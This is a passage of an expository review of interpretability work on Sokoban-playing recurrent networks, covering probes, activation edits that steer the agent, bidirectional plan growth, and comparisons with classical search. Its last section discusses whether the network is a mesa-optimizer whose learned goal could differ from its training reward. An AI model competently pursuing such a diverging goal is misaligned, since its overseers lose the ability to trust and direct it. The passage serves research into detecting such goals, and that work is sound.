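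The researchers made the same designs with four corridor lengths and rotated and reflected each level. The table shows how many thinking steps the Cambridge network needed to solve at least half of the 80 levels at each length.

| Corridor length in squares | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

(The paper's discussion of the results gives the second length as 4, but its description of the levels says 6. It also mentions eight designs, which would make 64 levels per length in eight orientations, not 80.)

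Each additional thinking step made up for about four more squares of corridor. The estimate is coarse because the researchers could only add whole steps, but it is well below the nine squares per step that the architecture allows. It is faster than the roughly two squares per step at which box routes spread on FAR.AI's 20x20 board, although that test used a different network and a much larger board.

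Bush and colleagues published five examples of the agent's decoded routes during thinking, all with corridors of length 14. The agent fails all five levels without thinking steps and solves them when given five thinking steps.

1. After the first three ticks, the plan is for the agent to step straight onto the nearer box's square, which pushes the box onto the entrance target.
2. During the following thinking steps, the agent's planned route to the far box grows backward through the corridor, from the far end toward the entrance.
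3. The route reaches the entrance target. The agent now has a planned step onto the square where the nearer box would end up.
4. The planned first push changes. In one level, the agent would have pushed the box up onto the target, and now it pushes it to the right instead.

Bush and colleagues regard the effect of corridor length as behavioral evidence of search. But any process that carries information along the corridor at a limited speed would take longer in a longer corridor, whether or not it compares alternative plans. In the five examples, the information that moves along the corridor is a planned route, and the first push changes only once this route arrives.

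### Edits in place of thinking steps

If the agent lacks only the last stretch of its route, writing that stretch into its memory should work as well as giving it more time to think. The edits in the 200 blocked-corridor levels from the previous section, which Bush and colleagues call Cutoff levels, were meant to do this. The levels consist of 25 designs with corridors of various lengths, each in eight orientations. The agent solves none of them by default, but the vast majority with enough thinking steps.

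The researchers repeated each edit at every tick until the agent moved the nearer box. The agent edit added a planned step onto the entrance target, the mark that backward growth would have added last. The box edit added a push of the nearer box out of the way, the conclusion the network should reach. A third edit combined the two.

At a suitable layer and strength, these edits let the agent solve levels that it otherwise fails. The agent edit is the more informative of the two single edits because it doesn't change the label for the nearer box's next push, so the network itself has to convert a planned step onto the target into a different push.

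The agent edit worked in the second layer but the box edit did not, and the box edit did much better in the third. Bush and colleagues attribute the difference to a computation they call "plan conflict detection". If the third layer compared the agent's route with the box's route, writing a mark for the agent there should trigger the comparison. Such a mark works much better in the second layer, so the comparison probably takes place there or on the way to the third.

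The other experiments count against a simpler explanation for the failures, that the probes were poor. The box probe is most accurate at the second layer, and in the Shortcut levels, box edits in the second layer and agent edits in the third mostly succeeded. The same kinds of vector can steer the agent from these layers, at least together with the "never" vectors that the Shortcut edits also used. In Cutoff levels, the box edit has to overcome a push that puts a box on a target in a single move, which is probably a much stronger competitor than a longer route.

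### Boards larger than the training boards

Both networks trained on an 8x8 playing area, where a few extra thinking steps are enough for most routes to grow. On larger boards, factors other than thinking time also limit how far a plan can extend.

The original FAR.AI network could not play on larger boards because its final fully connected layer accepts only a 10x10 grid. The recurrent layers have no such restriction, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final part with a much smaller one, which reads signs of the next move at every square of the third layer and combines them over the board. This replacement predicted the next move correctly only 77.9% of the time on medium levels, so the results probably understate what the recurrent layers can do.

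With this replacement, the network played a public collection of Sokoban levels. It solved 221 of the 486 levels that fit within 10x10 squares, 38 of the 203 with only one side longer than 10, and 64 of the 484 with both sides longer than 10. The largest solved levels had three to four times the area of a training level, and some had more than four boxes. Larger levels also tend to be harder in other ways, so the decline with size doesn't measure the effect of distance alone.

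The researchers tried 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 thinking steps. The table shows five of the 23 groups of levels in the collection.

| Group | Levels | Solved without thinking steps | Best result with thinking steps | Steps at the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitri & Yorick | 61 | 86.9% | 93.4% | 2 |
| Simple Sokoban | 61 | 55.7% | 62.3% | 16 |
| Sokogen | 78 | 37.2% | 43.6% | 4 |
| Microban | 155 | 31.0% | 31.6% | 64 |
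| XSokoban | 40 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 128 |

The best result is the highest of several attempts, so it slightly overstates the benefit of thinking steps. Even so, 18 of the 23 groups gained nothing beyond four steps. Of the five that did, Microban and XSokoban each gained only one level, and the network solved the XSokoban level only after 128 thinking steps. A route needs far fewer steps to cross such a board, so the network may have spent the time replacing one route with another. Long thinking can also hurt performance. The network could solve one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. During training, it would rarely have seen the same board so many times in a row.

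A simpler test used zig-zag levels, where the agent has to push boxes from the left side through a series of vertical lanes to targets on the right. These levels require few decisions, but the route is long. The network solved all of them up to 15x15 squares, which have five lanes, and failed from 16x16 on, no matter how many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards, the agent pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but could not find the rest of the route.

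### Why long routes fade

More thinking steps did not solve the zig-zag levels, so slow plan growth alone does not explain the failures. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the path channels on a 40x40 version of the level with three decision squares. The activations weakened as the route got longer, and the network could not extend it beyond 10 to 15 squares. They attribute this to training only on 10x10 boards, where the weights only needed to be strong enough for short distances.

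A simplified example shows why extra time doesn't help. Suppose each square copies its neighbor's activation multiplied by a constant $r$. A mark that starts with strength 1 then has strength $r^d$ at a distance of $d$ squares, however long the network computes. The table uses $r=0.85$ and the two larger values that result from multiplying the weights by 1.2 and 1.4.

| Distance in squares | $r = 0.85$ | $r = 1.02$ (weights × 1.2) | $r = 1.19$ (weights × 1.4) |
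|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 1.10 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 5.69 |
| 15 | 0.09 | 1.35 | 13.59 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 1.64 | 77.39 |

If the network needs an activation of at least 0.1, the unscaled route ends after 14 squares. A small increase in the weights removes this limit by moving $r$ from just below 1 to just above it. Activations in a real DRC are bounded, so with a large $r$ every mark would rise to the maximum and stay there. Its activation would then be the same whether or not a box or a target still supported it.

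The example is incomplete, because the unscaled network also solves a zig-zag level with five lanes, where the route is presumably much longer than 15 squares. The network may plan part of the route first and extend it as the box moves, since the point from which the plan grows moves with the box.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their explanation by multiplying the filters that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without further training. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25x25. It also solved the level with three decision squares at sizes up to 40x40. The original network had solved that level at 20x20 but failed at 30x30 and 40x40. The path channels kept their activations over longer distances, as the explanation predicts, but the activations still faded on much larger boards.

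The paper gives two different factors for the 40x40 level. Its main text reports that a factor of 1.4 allowed the network to hold the longer routes. Its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network with a factor of 1.4 stuck in the loop described earlier, unable to give up a wrong route. The appendix is more likely to be right because it describes the experiments in detail and includes pictures of the activations for both factors.

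Scaling all the network's weights, or only subsets such as the filters of the path channels, worked less well than scaling all the filters that update the hidden state. If weak extension kernels were the only cause of fading, strengthening the path channels alone should have been enough. The filters of the other channels apparently also help to keep a long route stable, though the researchers have not worked out how.

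## Other training runs, network shapes and games

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from two networks that share an architecture and play the same game. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. also examined other networks in less depth. They could read routes from the activations of every Sokoban network whose internals they studied, but they found evidence that routes grow from both ends in fewer of them.

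| Network | Readable routes | Edits redirect the agent | Growth from both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four more DRC(3,3) runs | Yes, in single channels | No results | Forward and backward kernels in all four, but no pictures of growing routes |
| DRC(1,9) | Yes | Yes | No claim |
| DRC(9,1) | Yes, in the later layers | Yes | No claim |
| ResNet with 24 blocks | Yes | Yes | One example level |
| DRC(3,3) playing Mini PacMan | Partly | No results | No claim; the game has no boxes or targets |

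### Four more runs of DRC(3,3)

Training starts from random weights, so the FAR.AI network could have arrived at its method by luck. To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different starting weights. They wrote a program to label the channels, which they had previously done by eye.

For each channel, the program computes the AUC for predicting each kind of movement, such as "a box moves left". It tries several small shifts of the channel and both signs of its activation, and assigns a label if the AUC exceeds 95%. A path channel counts as long-term if it predicts moves 50 steps away better than the next move, and as short-term if the reverse is true. The next action channels have separate tests that use only the next move.

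On the original network, the program found three of the four grid next action channels and all four pooled ones. For box and agent channels, its labels matched the manual ones with an F1 score of 73.7%. It counted 31 box channels, while the researchers had counted 20. Some of the 29 channels that they had classed as combined paths probably pass the program's threshold for a single direction. Its counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than as true totals.

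| Network | Box channels | Agent channels | Long-term | Short-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 |
| Run A | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 |
| Run B | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Run C | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 |
| Run D | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 |

Each network also has three or four next action channels of each type. Run A differs most from the rest, with only two long-term channels. Long-term channels hold the later push when two boxes cross the same square, so Run A should do worse than the others on such levels. Checking this would be a useful test of what these channels are for.

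Taufeeque and colleagues then averaged the filters between box channels, as they had for the original network. All four new networks have forward and backward kernels for every direction, so each can lengthen a route at both ends. This is the strongest evidence that training a DRC(3,3) on Sokoban regularly produces growth from both ends. The replication covers the straight kernels and the competition between directions, but not turn kernels or the retreat from dead ends.

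The evidence for winner-takes-all is less uniform. A figure caption in the paper attributes the pattern to all the networks, but the text attributes it to "most" of them and describes the connections between different directions as "negative or weaker". In the earlier example with two competing directions, negative connections tripled the leader's relative advantage at every pass. If the connections were instead weak but positive, so that each direction kept its factor of 1.2 and gained 0.2 times the other's activation, the difference between them would stay the same while their sum grew by 40% per pass. The leader's relative advantage would shrink, and both directions would remain active. A network with such connections would need another mechanism to select one direction.

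### When these structures appear in training

Taufeeque and colleagues also followed winner-takes-all through the saved training stages of the original network. They measured the average weight $s$ from each direction's channels to themselves and the average weight $c$ between channels of different directions, and combined them as

$$\frac{s-c}{|s|+|c|}.$$

The measure is +1 if each direction supports itself and inhibits the others, and −1 if the pattern is reversed. For the first 10 million training steps, both weights were close to zero and the measure was about −1. It then rose steeply and reached +1 at 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through the 2 billion training steps.

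The measure reaches +1 as soon as both weights have the right sign, however small. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 give the same value as 0.5 and −0.2, roughly the values at the end of training. So the arrangement was in place at 19 million steps, but the weights kept growing for the rest of training. Taufeeque and colleagues also write that the extension kernels and the winner-takes-all weights emerge in distinct phases. The two averages can't confirm this, because $s$ mixes a direction's support for its own square with its spread to neighboring squares.

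Routes could also be read from the Cambridge network early in training. Bush and colleagues trained new probes for each of the 50 early versions that they had tested with thinking steps, because the agent's play changes during training and the correct labels change with it. The probes' scores rose mostly within these first 50 million steps, but were still somewhat below the finished network's scores at the end of them. For all three layers, the versions with higher scores solved more additional levels, out of 1,000 medium ones, when given five thinking steps.

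Bush and colleagues conclude that the network reliably benefits from extra time only once its routes are well enough formed. The timing fits this, but part of the rise in the probes' scores may have a simpler cause. An untrained agent moves erratically, so no probe could predict its future moves well, even if the network already stored some kind of route.

### One layer or nine

Bush and colleagues trained two other networks that, like the DRC(3,3), make nine passes per step. DRC(1,9) runs one recurrent layer nine times with the same filters, while DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once, each with its own filters. Both networks trained for 100 million steps, compared with 250 million for the main Cambridge network, which probably explains part of their lower success rates.

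| | DRC(1,9) | DRC(9,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen levels solved | 84.9% | 94.2% |
| Additional medium levels solved with five thinking steps | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Extra ticks in five thinking steps | 45 | 5 |

In the single-layer network, one set of filters has to start the routes, lengthen them, resolve conflicts and prepare the next move, but probes can still decode the routes. The 1x1 probes do much better than probes trained only on the board, and 3x3 probes improve on them only a little. The decoded plans also become more accurate over the 45 extra ticks. In the Shortcut levels, edits with the probe vectors very often made the agent take the longer walking path. The edits worked less often for box routes, but still far more often than edits with random vectors.

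However, extra time hardly improved this network's play, even though the decoded plans got better at predicting the agent's moves. If the test used 1,000 medium levels, as the main experiment did, the 0.8% improvement is eight levels, which could be chance. The DRC(1,9) may settle more firmly on wrong plans, perhaps because a single layer has too few filters to correct them.

In the nine-layer network, probes read box routes reliably only from layers 6 to 8 and agent routes only from layers 8 and 9. Edits had to be four times the standard strength. Edits to box routes worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network stores box routes in several layers but changes them in only one.

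This would also explain why the DRC(9,1) took more steps than the other two networks to arrive at a plan. In a DRC(3,3), all three layers hold routes, so all nine passes can lengthen them. If only one to three of the DRC(9,1)'s nine layers lengthen box routes, the network can lengthen a route far fewer times before each move, so extra steps help more.

Bush and colleagues published pictures of the box routes in both networks over the first 12 steps of three levels. The pictures show each plan only after the last tick of a step, so the DRC(1,9) makes nine passes between pictures. They can show that a plan improves, but they miss most of the growth that would reveal its direction.

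An even smaller network shows that a benefit from thinking steps is weak evidence about the mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues report success rates for a DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per step.

| Network | Medium levels | Medium, six thinking steps | Hard levels | Hard, six thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 28.1% | 33.9% | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| DRC(3,3) | 76.6% | 81.3% | 42.8% | 49.7% |

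On medium levels, the DRC(1,1) gains slightly more than the DRC(3,3), even though six steps give it only six passes, fewer than the DRC(3,3) makes before a single move. The DRC(1,1) may build routes in the same way but more slowly, though the success rates alone aren't enough to confirm this.

### A network without memory

The ResNet that Bush and colleagues trained for 250 million steps has no recurrence. It has 24 blocks, each with two 32-channel convolutions, and adds each block's input to its output. It keeps no state between moves, so it has to compute its plan from scratch each time, and showing it the same board repeatedly can't help. A DRC layer can apply the same extension kernel at every tick, but the ResNet would have to learn a separate one for each block.

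Even so, the routes become clearer from block to block, much as they do from tick to tick in a DRC. The 1x1 probes for box directions improve up to about block 10 and then get worse, while those for agent directions improve up to about block 16. Bush and colleagues infer that the network first plans the box movements and then its own. This matches the order in the FAR.AI network, where the agent channels copy the box routes.

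Bush and colleagues illustrate four levels, and only one provides evidence that plans grow from both ends. Over the first ten blocks in that level, routes grow forward from the boxes at the lower left and backward from the targets at the upper right. In the first block, the decoded plan sends both left-hand boxes to the leftmost target. The upper-left box can reach only that target, and the lower-left box's route later changes to a target further away. By block 10, the network has a working plan in two of the four levels, including this one.

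Edits to the ResNet again needed four times the standard strength. They worked very well in the first block for both box and agent routes, although the probes are more accurate in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network forms an initial plan in the first block and refines it afterwards. The first-block edits may also have worked well partly because they had 23 more blocks in which to take effect. In later blocks, edits to agent routes worked better than edits to box routes, which would make sense if the box routes are settled by then.

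Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a convolutional ResNet, a transformer or an ordinary LSTM might learn a different algorithm from the DRC's. The one illustrated level suggests that a ResNet doesn't necessarily do so, but nobody has traced extension kernels through its weights. That comparison would be especially useful because each ResNet block has its own filters, so it would show whether training finds the same rule repeatedly when the architecture doesn't impose it.

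### Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps on Mini PacMan, a maze game on a 13x13 grid. The agent eats food from every open square while ghosts chase it. Eating one of four pills makes the ghosts flee and lets the agent eat them for 20 turns. When all the food is gone, the maze fills with food again.

The agent approach label from Sokoban was hard to read from this network, probably in part because the agent eventually has to visit nearly every open square. A label that covers the rest of the game therefore contains little information about the agent's current plan. After some experimentation, Bush and colleagues limited the label to the next 16 steps. A 1x1 probe could then predict fairly well whether the agent would visit a square within that time, but a 3x3 probe was much better at also predicting the direction of approach. The results don't show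 whether the network stores only which squares the agent will visit or also stores the directions, spread over neighboring squares.

The decoded squares mostly form connected paths, often toward a pill or a ghost that the agent can eat, and the paths develop over successive steps. Unlike in Sokoban, large parts of the plan keep changing, which makes sense because the ghosts move. The probes scored fairly low, and Bush and colleagues think the probes' labels only correlate with what the network uses.

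Mini PacMan has no boxes or targets, but a path to a pill could still grow from both ends, the agent and the pill. Pictures of the plan after every tick might reveal this, but the published ones show it only once per step. Bush and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary, and they did not edit the plans to see whether the agent would follow.

### AI agents re-examine a Sokoban network

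*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) tested whether AI agents could rediscover the Cambridge paper's findings. Du and Chung gave a group of language model agents the research question, the game and a trained Sokoban network, but not the paper or internet access. The agents ran their own experiments and wrote reports on the results. Du and Chung divided the paper's main findings into 11 parts, and an automated grader checked which parts each report stated and supported with evidence.

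Across three runs, the reports recovered 75.8% of the parts on average.

| Kind of finding | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Reading planned movements with probes | 99.1% |
| How plans form and change | 63.9% |
| Steering the agent with edits | 60.5% |

The agents missed that plans grow from both ends, but this isn't evidence against it, since a report could also earn no credit if the agents had not looked for it. Du and Chung observe that the agents usually found suitable labels to probe for but struggled to turn them into deeper explanations.

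The successes are only partly independent confirmation, because Chung is an author of the Cambridge paper, the setup came from that paper, and the paper may have been in some of the language models' training data. The grading seems reliable, because an author of the original paper graded six reports without knowing which system had written them and agreed with the automated grader on 64 of 66 judgments.

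The scores suggest that the agents came close to the missing finding, that plans grow from both ends. This was one of four parts in the category on how plans form, along with gradual refinement, the revision of bad plans and the parallel growth of several partial plans. If no report earned credit for growth from both ends, the category could average 63.9% only if more than half of the gradings gave credit for parallel growth. In that case, the agents apparently saw several pieces of route growing at once but did not work out which ends they grew from.

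## Comparison with classical bidirectional search

Routes in a DRC grow from boxes and from targets until they join, much as a bidirectional search grows from a start and a goal. To work out how far the resemblance goes, Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts that a search algorithm needs:

- A representation of states, the situations among which the algorithm searches.
- A transition model, which determines the states that each action leads to.
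- A heuristic, which determines the state to expand next. Expanding a state means computing the states that can follow it.
- A value function, which determines the plan to choose once the search ends.

The heuristic and the value function do different jobs, as the following programs show. Stockfish is a chess program, and the others appeared earlier.

| Program | Heuristic: what to expand next | Value: which plan to choose |
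|---|---|---|
| A* | The position with the lowest sum of steps so far and estimated steps remaining | The actual length of the completed path |
| Stockfish | Rules for ordering moves and for skipping unpromising ones | A learned evaluation of the positions where the search stops |
| AlphaZero and MuZero | A formula that combines value estimates so far with the network's move preferences | Estimates passed back from the positions explored |

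Taufeeque and colleagues write that parts of the trained DRC correspond to all four. But the examples in their conclusion are a plan representation, a transition function and a value function, with no heuristic. In their conference slides, they also list three, writing that they can identify the plans, the transition model and "sort of a value function".

### Whole boards and single boxes

For a classical Sokoban solver, a state is a whole board, meaning the squares of all the boxes and of the agent. Take a level with 30 open squares and four boxes. The boxes are interchangeable, so the number of ways to place them is

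$$\binom{30}{4} = 27{,}405.$$

The agent can stand on any of the other 26 squares, so there are at most $27{,}405 \times 26 = 712{,}530$ positions. Many of them cannot be reached from the starting board, and a solver can also treat all the squares the agent can reach without pushing as equivalent. Even so, a search through this level may have to store a large number of boards.

The FAR.AI network has no known representation of whole future boards, only marks in its path channels. A mark doesn't indicate which box it is for. In the example level, 30 squares and four directions allow only 120 different box marks, counting the several channels for each direction as one, and all four boxes share these marks.

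The network's 120 marks can be on or off in $2^{120}$ combinations, so it has plenty of capacity. But each combination represents a set of routes, and the network builds all of them on the current board.

The blocked-corridor levels show what a network can miss when it doesn't compute the board after each push. The routes for the nearer box and the far box can both be complete, and each would work if the other box weren't there. A solver that computed the board after the first push would find that the agent can no longer reach the far box, and would discard that push.

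The network can usually manage without simulating future boards because it receives the new board after every move, and its remaining routes adjust to it. A search program would get some of this information by simulation. The network's approach works as long as its early pushes don't make the puzzle unsolvable, which in Sokoban they often do.

The first version of the FAR.AI paper, from June 2025, already listed the separate treatment of boxes as a difference from classical search. "Separate" seems too strong for the Cambridge network, where Bush and colleagues saw one box's route change after it conflicted with another's. The routes of different boxes must influence each other somehow, even if nobody has found the weights responsible.

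### Backward from a solved board

A backward search in Sokoban starts from solved boards, with a box on every target and the agent on any other open square. It then undoes pushes by having the agent pull boxes. For example, if a push moved the agent from column 1 to column 2 and a box from column 2 to column 3, undoing it moves the agent back to column 1 and the box back to column 2. A pull therefore needs two free squares in a line, one for the box and one for the agent.

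A backward search can pull a box only if two squares are free, one for the box and one for the agent, but the backward kernel needs only the box's square to be free. Suppose that column 0 is a wall, columns 1 and 2 are open, and the target is in column 3. The kernel marks "right" in column 2, and on the next pass it marks "right" in column 1. The mark in column 2 is valid because the agent can push from column 1, but the mark in column 1 would require the agent to stand inside the wall. A backward search never generates that pull, whereas the DRC generates the mark and something else, such as a negative signal from the encoder, has to remove it.

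Shoham and Elidan (2021), in *Solving Sokoban with Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning*, built a program that does search backward over whole boards. It works in two stages:

1. A backward agent starts on the solved board and pulls boxes. Its only reward comes when all the boxes are off their targets. It doesn't have to return them to their original squares, which would be as hard as the original puzzle. A search tree, guided by a learned value function, produces one backward path of boards.
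2. A forward agent searches from the real starting board with its own value function. Besides simple features, such as the number of boxes on targets, this function receives two hints from the backward path. One is the distance from the current board to the closest board on the path. The other counts how many boxes the agent has packed in the order that the path implies.

When the distance reaches zero, the program has found a solution, because playing the rest of the backward path in reverse finishes the level. A meeting in this program therefore involves every box, whereas a meeting in the DRC involves one route for one box. Even four such DRC meetings don't guarantee a solution, because corridors can be blocked.

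Shoham and Elidan trained both agents on 155 beginner levels and tested them on the 90 levels of the standard XSokoban collection. The program solved 88, but only 60 when trained without the hints. Adding easier, near-finished positions to the training data instead of the hints helped only a little. They attribute this to a difference between good play near the end, where the agent may block passages as it fills the targets, and good play at the start. The DRC's backward kernels apply the same rule at every square, so they don't account for this difference.

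The FAR.AI network solved at most two of the 40 XSokoban levels the researchers tried it on. The gap between it and Shoham and Elidan's program is weak evidence about the value of whole-board states, because the network ran on boards larger than any in its training, with an improvised output layer, and their program had an explicit search tree.

Bidirectional search is usually used because it examines far fewer positions than forward search. If every position leads to two new ones and the solution takes 20 pushes, a forward search reaches $2^{20}$, or about a million, positions at its last level. Two searches that meet in the middle reach $2 \times 2^{10}$, or about two thousand, at their last levels combined. Bush and colleagues suggest that this efficiency may explain why DRC networks rivaled architectures with built-in forward search in the experiments by Guez and colleagues.

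The saving doesn't carry over to the DRC. A convolution computes every square on every pass, so a pass takes the same work however many ends are growing. Growing a route from both ends only shortens the time to complete it, by about half in the earlier single-row example. That still helps a network that has to move after three ticks, but the advantage is much smaller than the one that makes bidirectional search attractive to programmers.

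### Choosing what to extend

A* keeps a list of the positions it has found but not yet expanded, and uses a heuristic to choose which one to expand next. The DRC has no such list. On every pass, its kernels extend every free end of every segment where they can. In this respect, the most similar classical algorithm is breadth-first search, which expands all positions one step away, then all positions two steps away, and so on.

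The network's preference for straight lines and its pull toward boxes and targets both resemble a heuristic. The pull works only when a box and a target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other, whereas a typical Sokoban heuristic, which adds up the distances between the boxes and their nearest targets, works at any range. Long routes in the DRC fade at about the same distance on large boards. Both limits may have the same cause, which is that signals from a distant target die out before they can influence a segment.

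The network can still count as searching even if its heuristic is weak. Breadth-first search follows a fixed order and doesn't estimate which positions are promising, yet it is a standard search algorithm. The four-part list describes efficient search better than search in general.

How far the network has to extend a plan depends on the number of squares, not the number of decisions. A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post in which FAR.AI researchers introduced their network, asked whether it could skip over the extra steps in a lengthened hallway, since they add no new choices. A later experiment by Bush and colleagues suggests that it can't. The Cambridge network needed roughly one more thinking step for every four squares of extra corridor. Plain breadth-first search also needs more steps when a corridor is longer, so this result doesn't distinguish the network from a search.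 It does count against the idea that the network plans in larger units, such as "go through the corridor".

### Activations as value

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations in the path channels to a value function, because kernels pass them along a route and the strongest activation determines which route survives. The natural comparison is with a Q-function, which gives the total future reward for taking an action in a state and playing well afterwards. A path channel also holds a number for a state and an action, if the state is only the square of one box and the action is the direction of the push.

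A Q-function for a single box can be worked out by hand. Leave out discounting, the agent's walking and the bonus for finishing the level, and use FAR.AI's penalty of 0.1 per step. If $r$ is the immediate reward for pushing a box off square $x$ in direction $d$, and $\delta_d$ is one square in that direction, then

$$Q(x,d) = r + \max_{d'} Q(x+\delta_d,\, d').$$

Suppose a box has to travel right from square 1 to a target on square 5. The last push, from square 4, earns 1 point for reaching the target and loses 0.1, so its value is 0.9. The value falls by 0.1 for each square further from the target.

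For comparison, the averaging rule from the dead-end example sets each square to the mean of its two neighbors. The ends, squares 0 and 5, are each fixed at 1 if a box or target supports the route there, and at 0 otherwise.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of pushing right | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Averaging rule, support at both ends | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
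| Averaging rule, support at the target end only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The Q-values depend only on what lies ahead. Pushing a box right from square 3 is worth 0.8 whether or not any box could ever reach that square. Under the averaging rule, the number on square 3 also depends on what lies behind it, so it falls from 1 to 0.6 when the box end loses its support. All the numbers along the route adjust to each other until none of them changes, rather than copying a square that has a value of its own. The first version of the FAR.AI paper describes the value of a route as an equilibrium in this sense.

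The table also shows the effect of leaving out a penalty per step. With support at both ends, a 40-square route would have the same values as this four-square one, 1 everywhere, but its Q-values would be far lower. The real network's values are less regular, but they don't measure length either, which is how a 13-square route could beat a 7-square route in the experiment described earlier.

The network has a separate output, $v_t$, that estimates future reward and is compared in training with the reward received. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the network probably computes it by counting the active squares in the path channels. This would make sense because each remaining step loses 0.1 points, so 30 marked steps would mean a loss of 3. But the estimate would be for a plan that the network already has, and it is used only in training, not to choose between routes during play.

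Calling the activations a value function also risks circularity. If a route's value is defined as its activation, the claim that the winner-takes-all competition picks the route with the highest value cannot be false. The claim has content only if activation depends on something that makes a route good. It does to some extent, because walls and blocked squares lower a route's activation, and a connection to both a box and a target raises it. So the activations seem to measure whether a route works, and hardly at all how much reward it would bring, which makes "sort of a value function" a fair description.

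A search also compares several candidate plans, and evidence that these networks do so has grown since 2024. In the FAR.AI network, two routes can compete at a box's square. In the Cambridge network, the three layers sometimes held slightly different plans at once. Bush and colleagues saw layers temporarily add a mistake to an otherwise correct plan, and they suspect that the network was considering variations. The mistakes almost always disappeared in later steps. They could also be noise that the next passes remove, and the examples don't show which explanation is right.

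### Which box to push when

A map of routes leaves the order of the pushes open. If each of four boxes needs five pushes, the number of ways to interleave them is

$$\frac{20!}{(5!)^4} = 11{,}732{,}745{,}024.$$

Most of these orders may be impossible or involve a lot of walking. A search over whole boards finds the order itself, because each push of any box is one transition and a solution is a sequence of transitions. In Shoham and Elidan's program, the backward path provides an order in advance, since the box that the agent pulls off its target first should be packed last.

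Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the FAR.AI network decides when to switch between boxes. The division into short-term and long-term channels roughly indicates which of two pushes from the same square comes first, but it doesn't give the order of pushes of different boxes in different places.

The network may switch between boxes without following a schedule. The agent-movement channels fill in the agent's walk to a box one square at a time, so the route to the nearest box is complete first and should win the competition at the agent's square. While the agent pushes a box in a straight line, that box is always the nearest. When the box's route turns, the agent has to walk around it, and another box may then be closer. If this is right, the switches should happen mostly at these turns. The researchers have published no data on where they happen.

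### How the wording changed

In the first version of their FAR.AI paper, from June 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues likened several mechanisms in the network to parts of "classic bidirectional search". The title began with *Interpreting learned search* and named a transition model and a value function. The ICLR 2026 abstract doesn't use the word "search" or mention a value function. They now describe a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" and make a weaker claim about the transition model, as described earlier.

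The researchers haven't dropped the comparison entirely. In the main text of a version with the new abstract, they still liken the process to "something like a standard bidirectional search algorithm", and they keep the section on value. Bush and colleagues at Cambridge also vary their wording a little, describing a "strong resemblance" to parallelized bidirectional search in their paper and "similarities" in their slides.

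The newer wording, "planning-like", fits the four-part test better because it doesn't imply that the network meets the test in full. The network represents plans, but not the states that a Sokoban search would go through. It has part of a transition model, something that resembles a value function, and at most a weak heuristic.

"Planning," as Bush and colleagues define it, is a less demanding term than "search." The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Older definitions in reinforcement learning also require an explicit world model, but Bush and colleagues deliberately omit this requirement because a model-free agent would otherwise fail by definition. The decoded routes are good evidence that the agent forms plans, and the edits with probe vectors are good evidence that plans influence its actions. The evidence for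 evaluation is the weakest. It consists of handmade levels in which the agent replaces a bad route with a better one, but this could happen because a negative signal weakens the bad route, without any prediction of where the route would lead.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that pursues a goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in a 2019 paper about the risks of such systems. Training is an optimization process that adjusts a network's weights to increase reward. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, its goal may differ from the reward, and it could competently pursue the wrong thing. AI safety researchers use the term "inner alignment" for the task of preventing this. In 2024 they had many ideas about mesa-optimizers but, in the FAR.AI team's view, no clear-cut example to study. *Pacing Outside the Box* presented the Sokoban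 network as that example.

The evidence in 2024 was mostly behavioral. Extra time helped the agent, and it walked in circles to get that time. A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box* asked why this should count as search, since the network might use the time to process the current board more elaborately, as a deeper network without recurrence would. The commenter also noted that Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to be "internally searching through a search space". FAR.AI also leaned against calling the process search in its own 2024 study, which is somewhat at odds with the announcement.

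Later work partly answers the question about extra processing. During the added passes, the network extends routes, drops failed ones and chooses between competing ones, so the passes contribute to a plan. But the distinction between planning and processing in a deep network has never been sharp, because probes also find routes that get clearer from block to block in the ResNet, which has no recurrence.

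By 2025 the FAR.AI researchers were more definite, and wrote that their paper settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. Their evidence is that gradient descent produced the network, that the network contains a planning process, and that its value function can be read from the path channels. They also point out that this value function differs from the training reward "in benign ways", since it doesn't penalize each step. In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion, and call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

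An older FAR.AI experiment shows how low the bar can be. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a recurrent convolutional network that learned from labeled examples to mark the path between two points in a 9x9 maze. Applied to a 33x33 maze, it appeared to work as follows:

1. The network gives a positive value to the two end points and a negative value to every dead end.
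2. These values spread along the corridors.
3. At a junction, the spread waits until values have arrived from all corridors but one. If all of them are negative, the junction becomes negative. If one is positive, it becomes positive. The value then continues into the remaining corridor.

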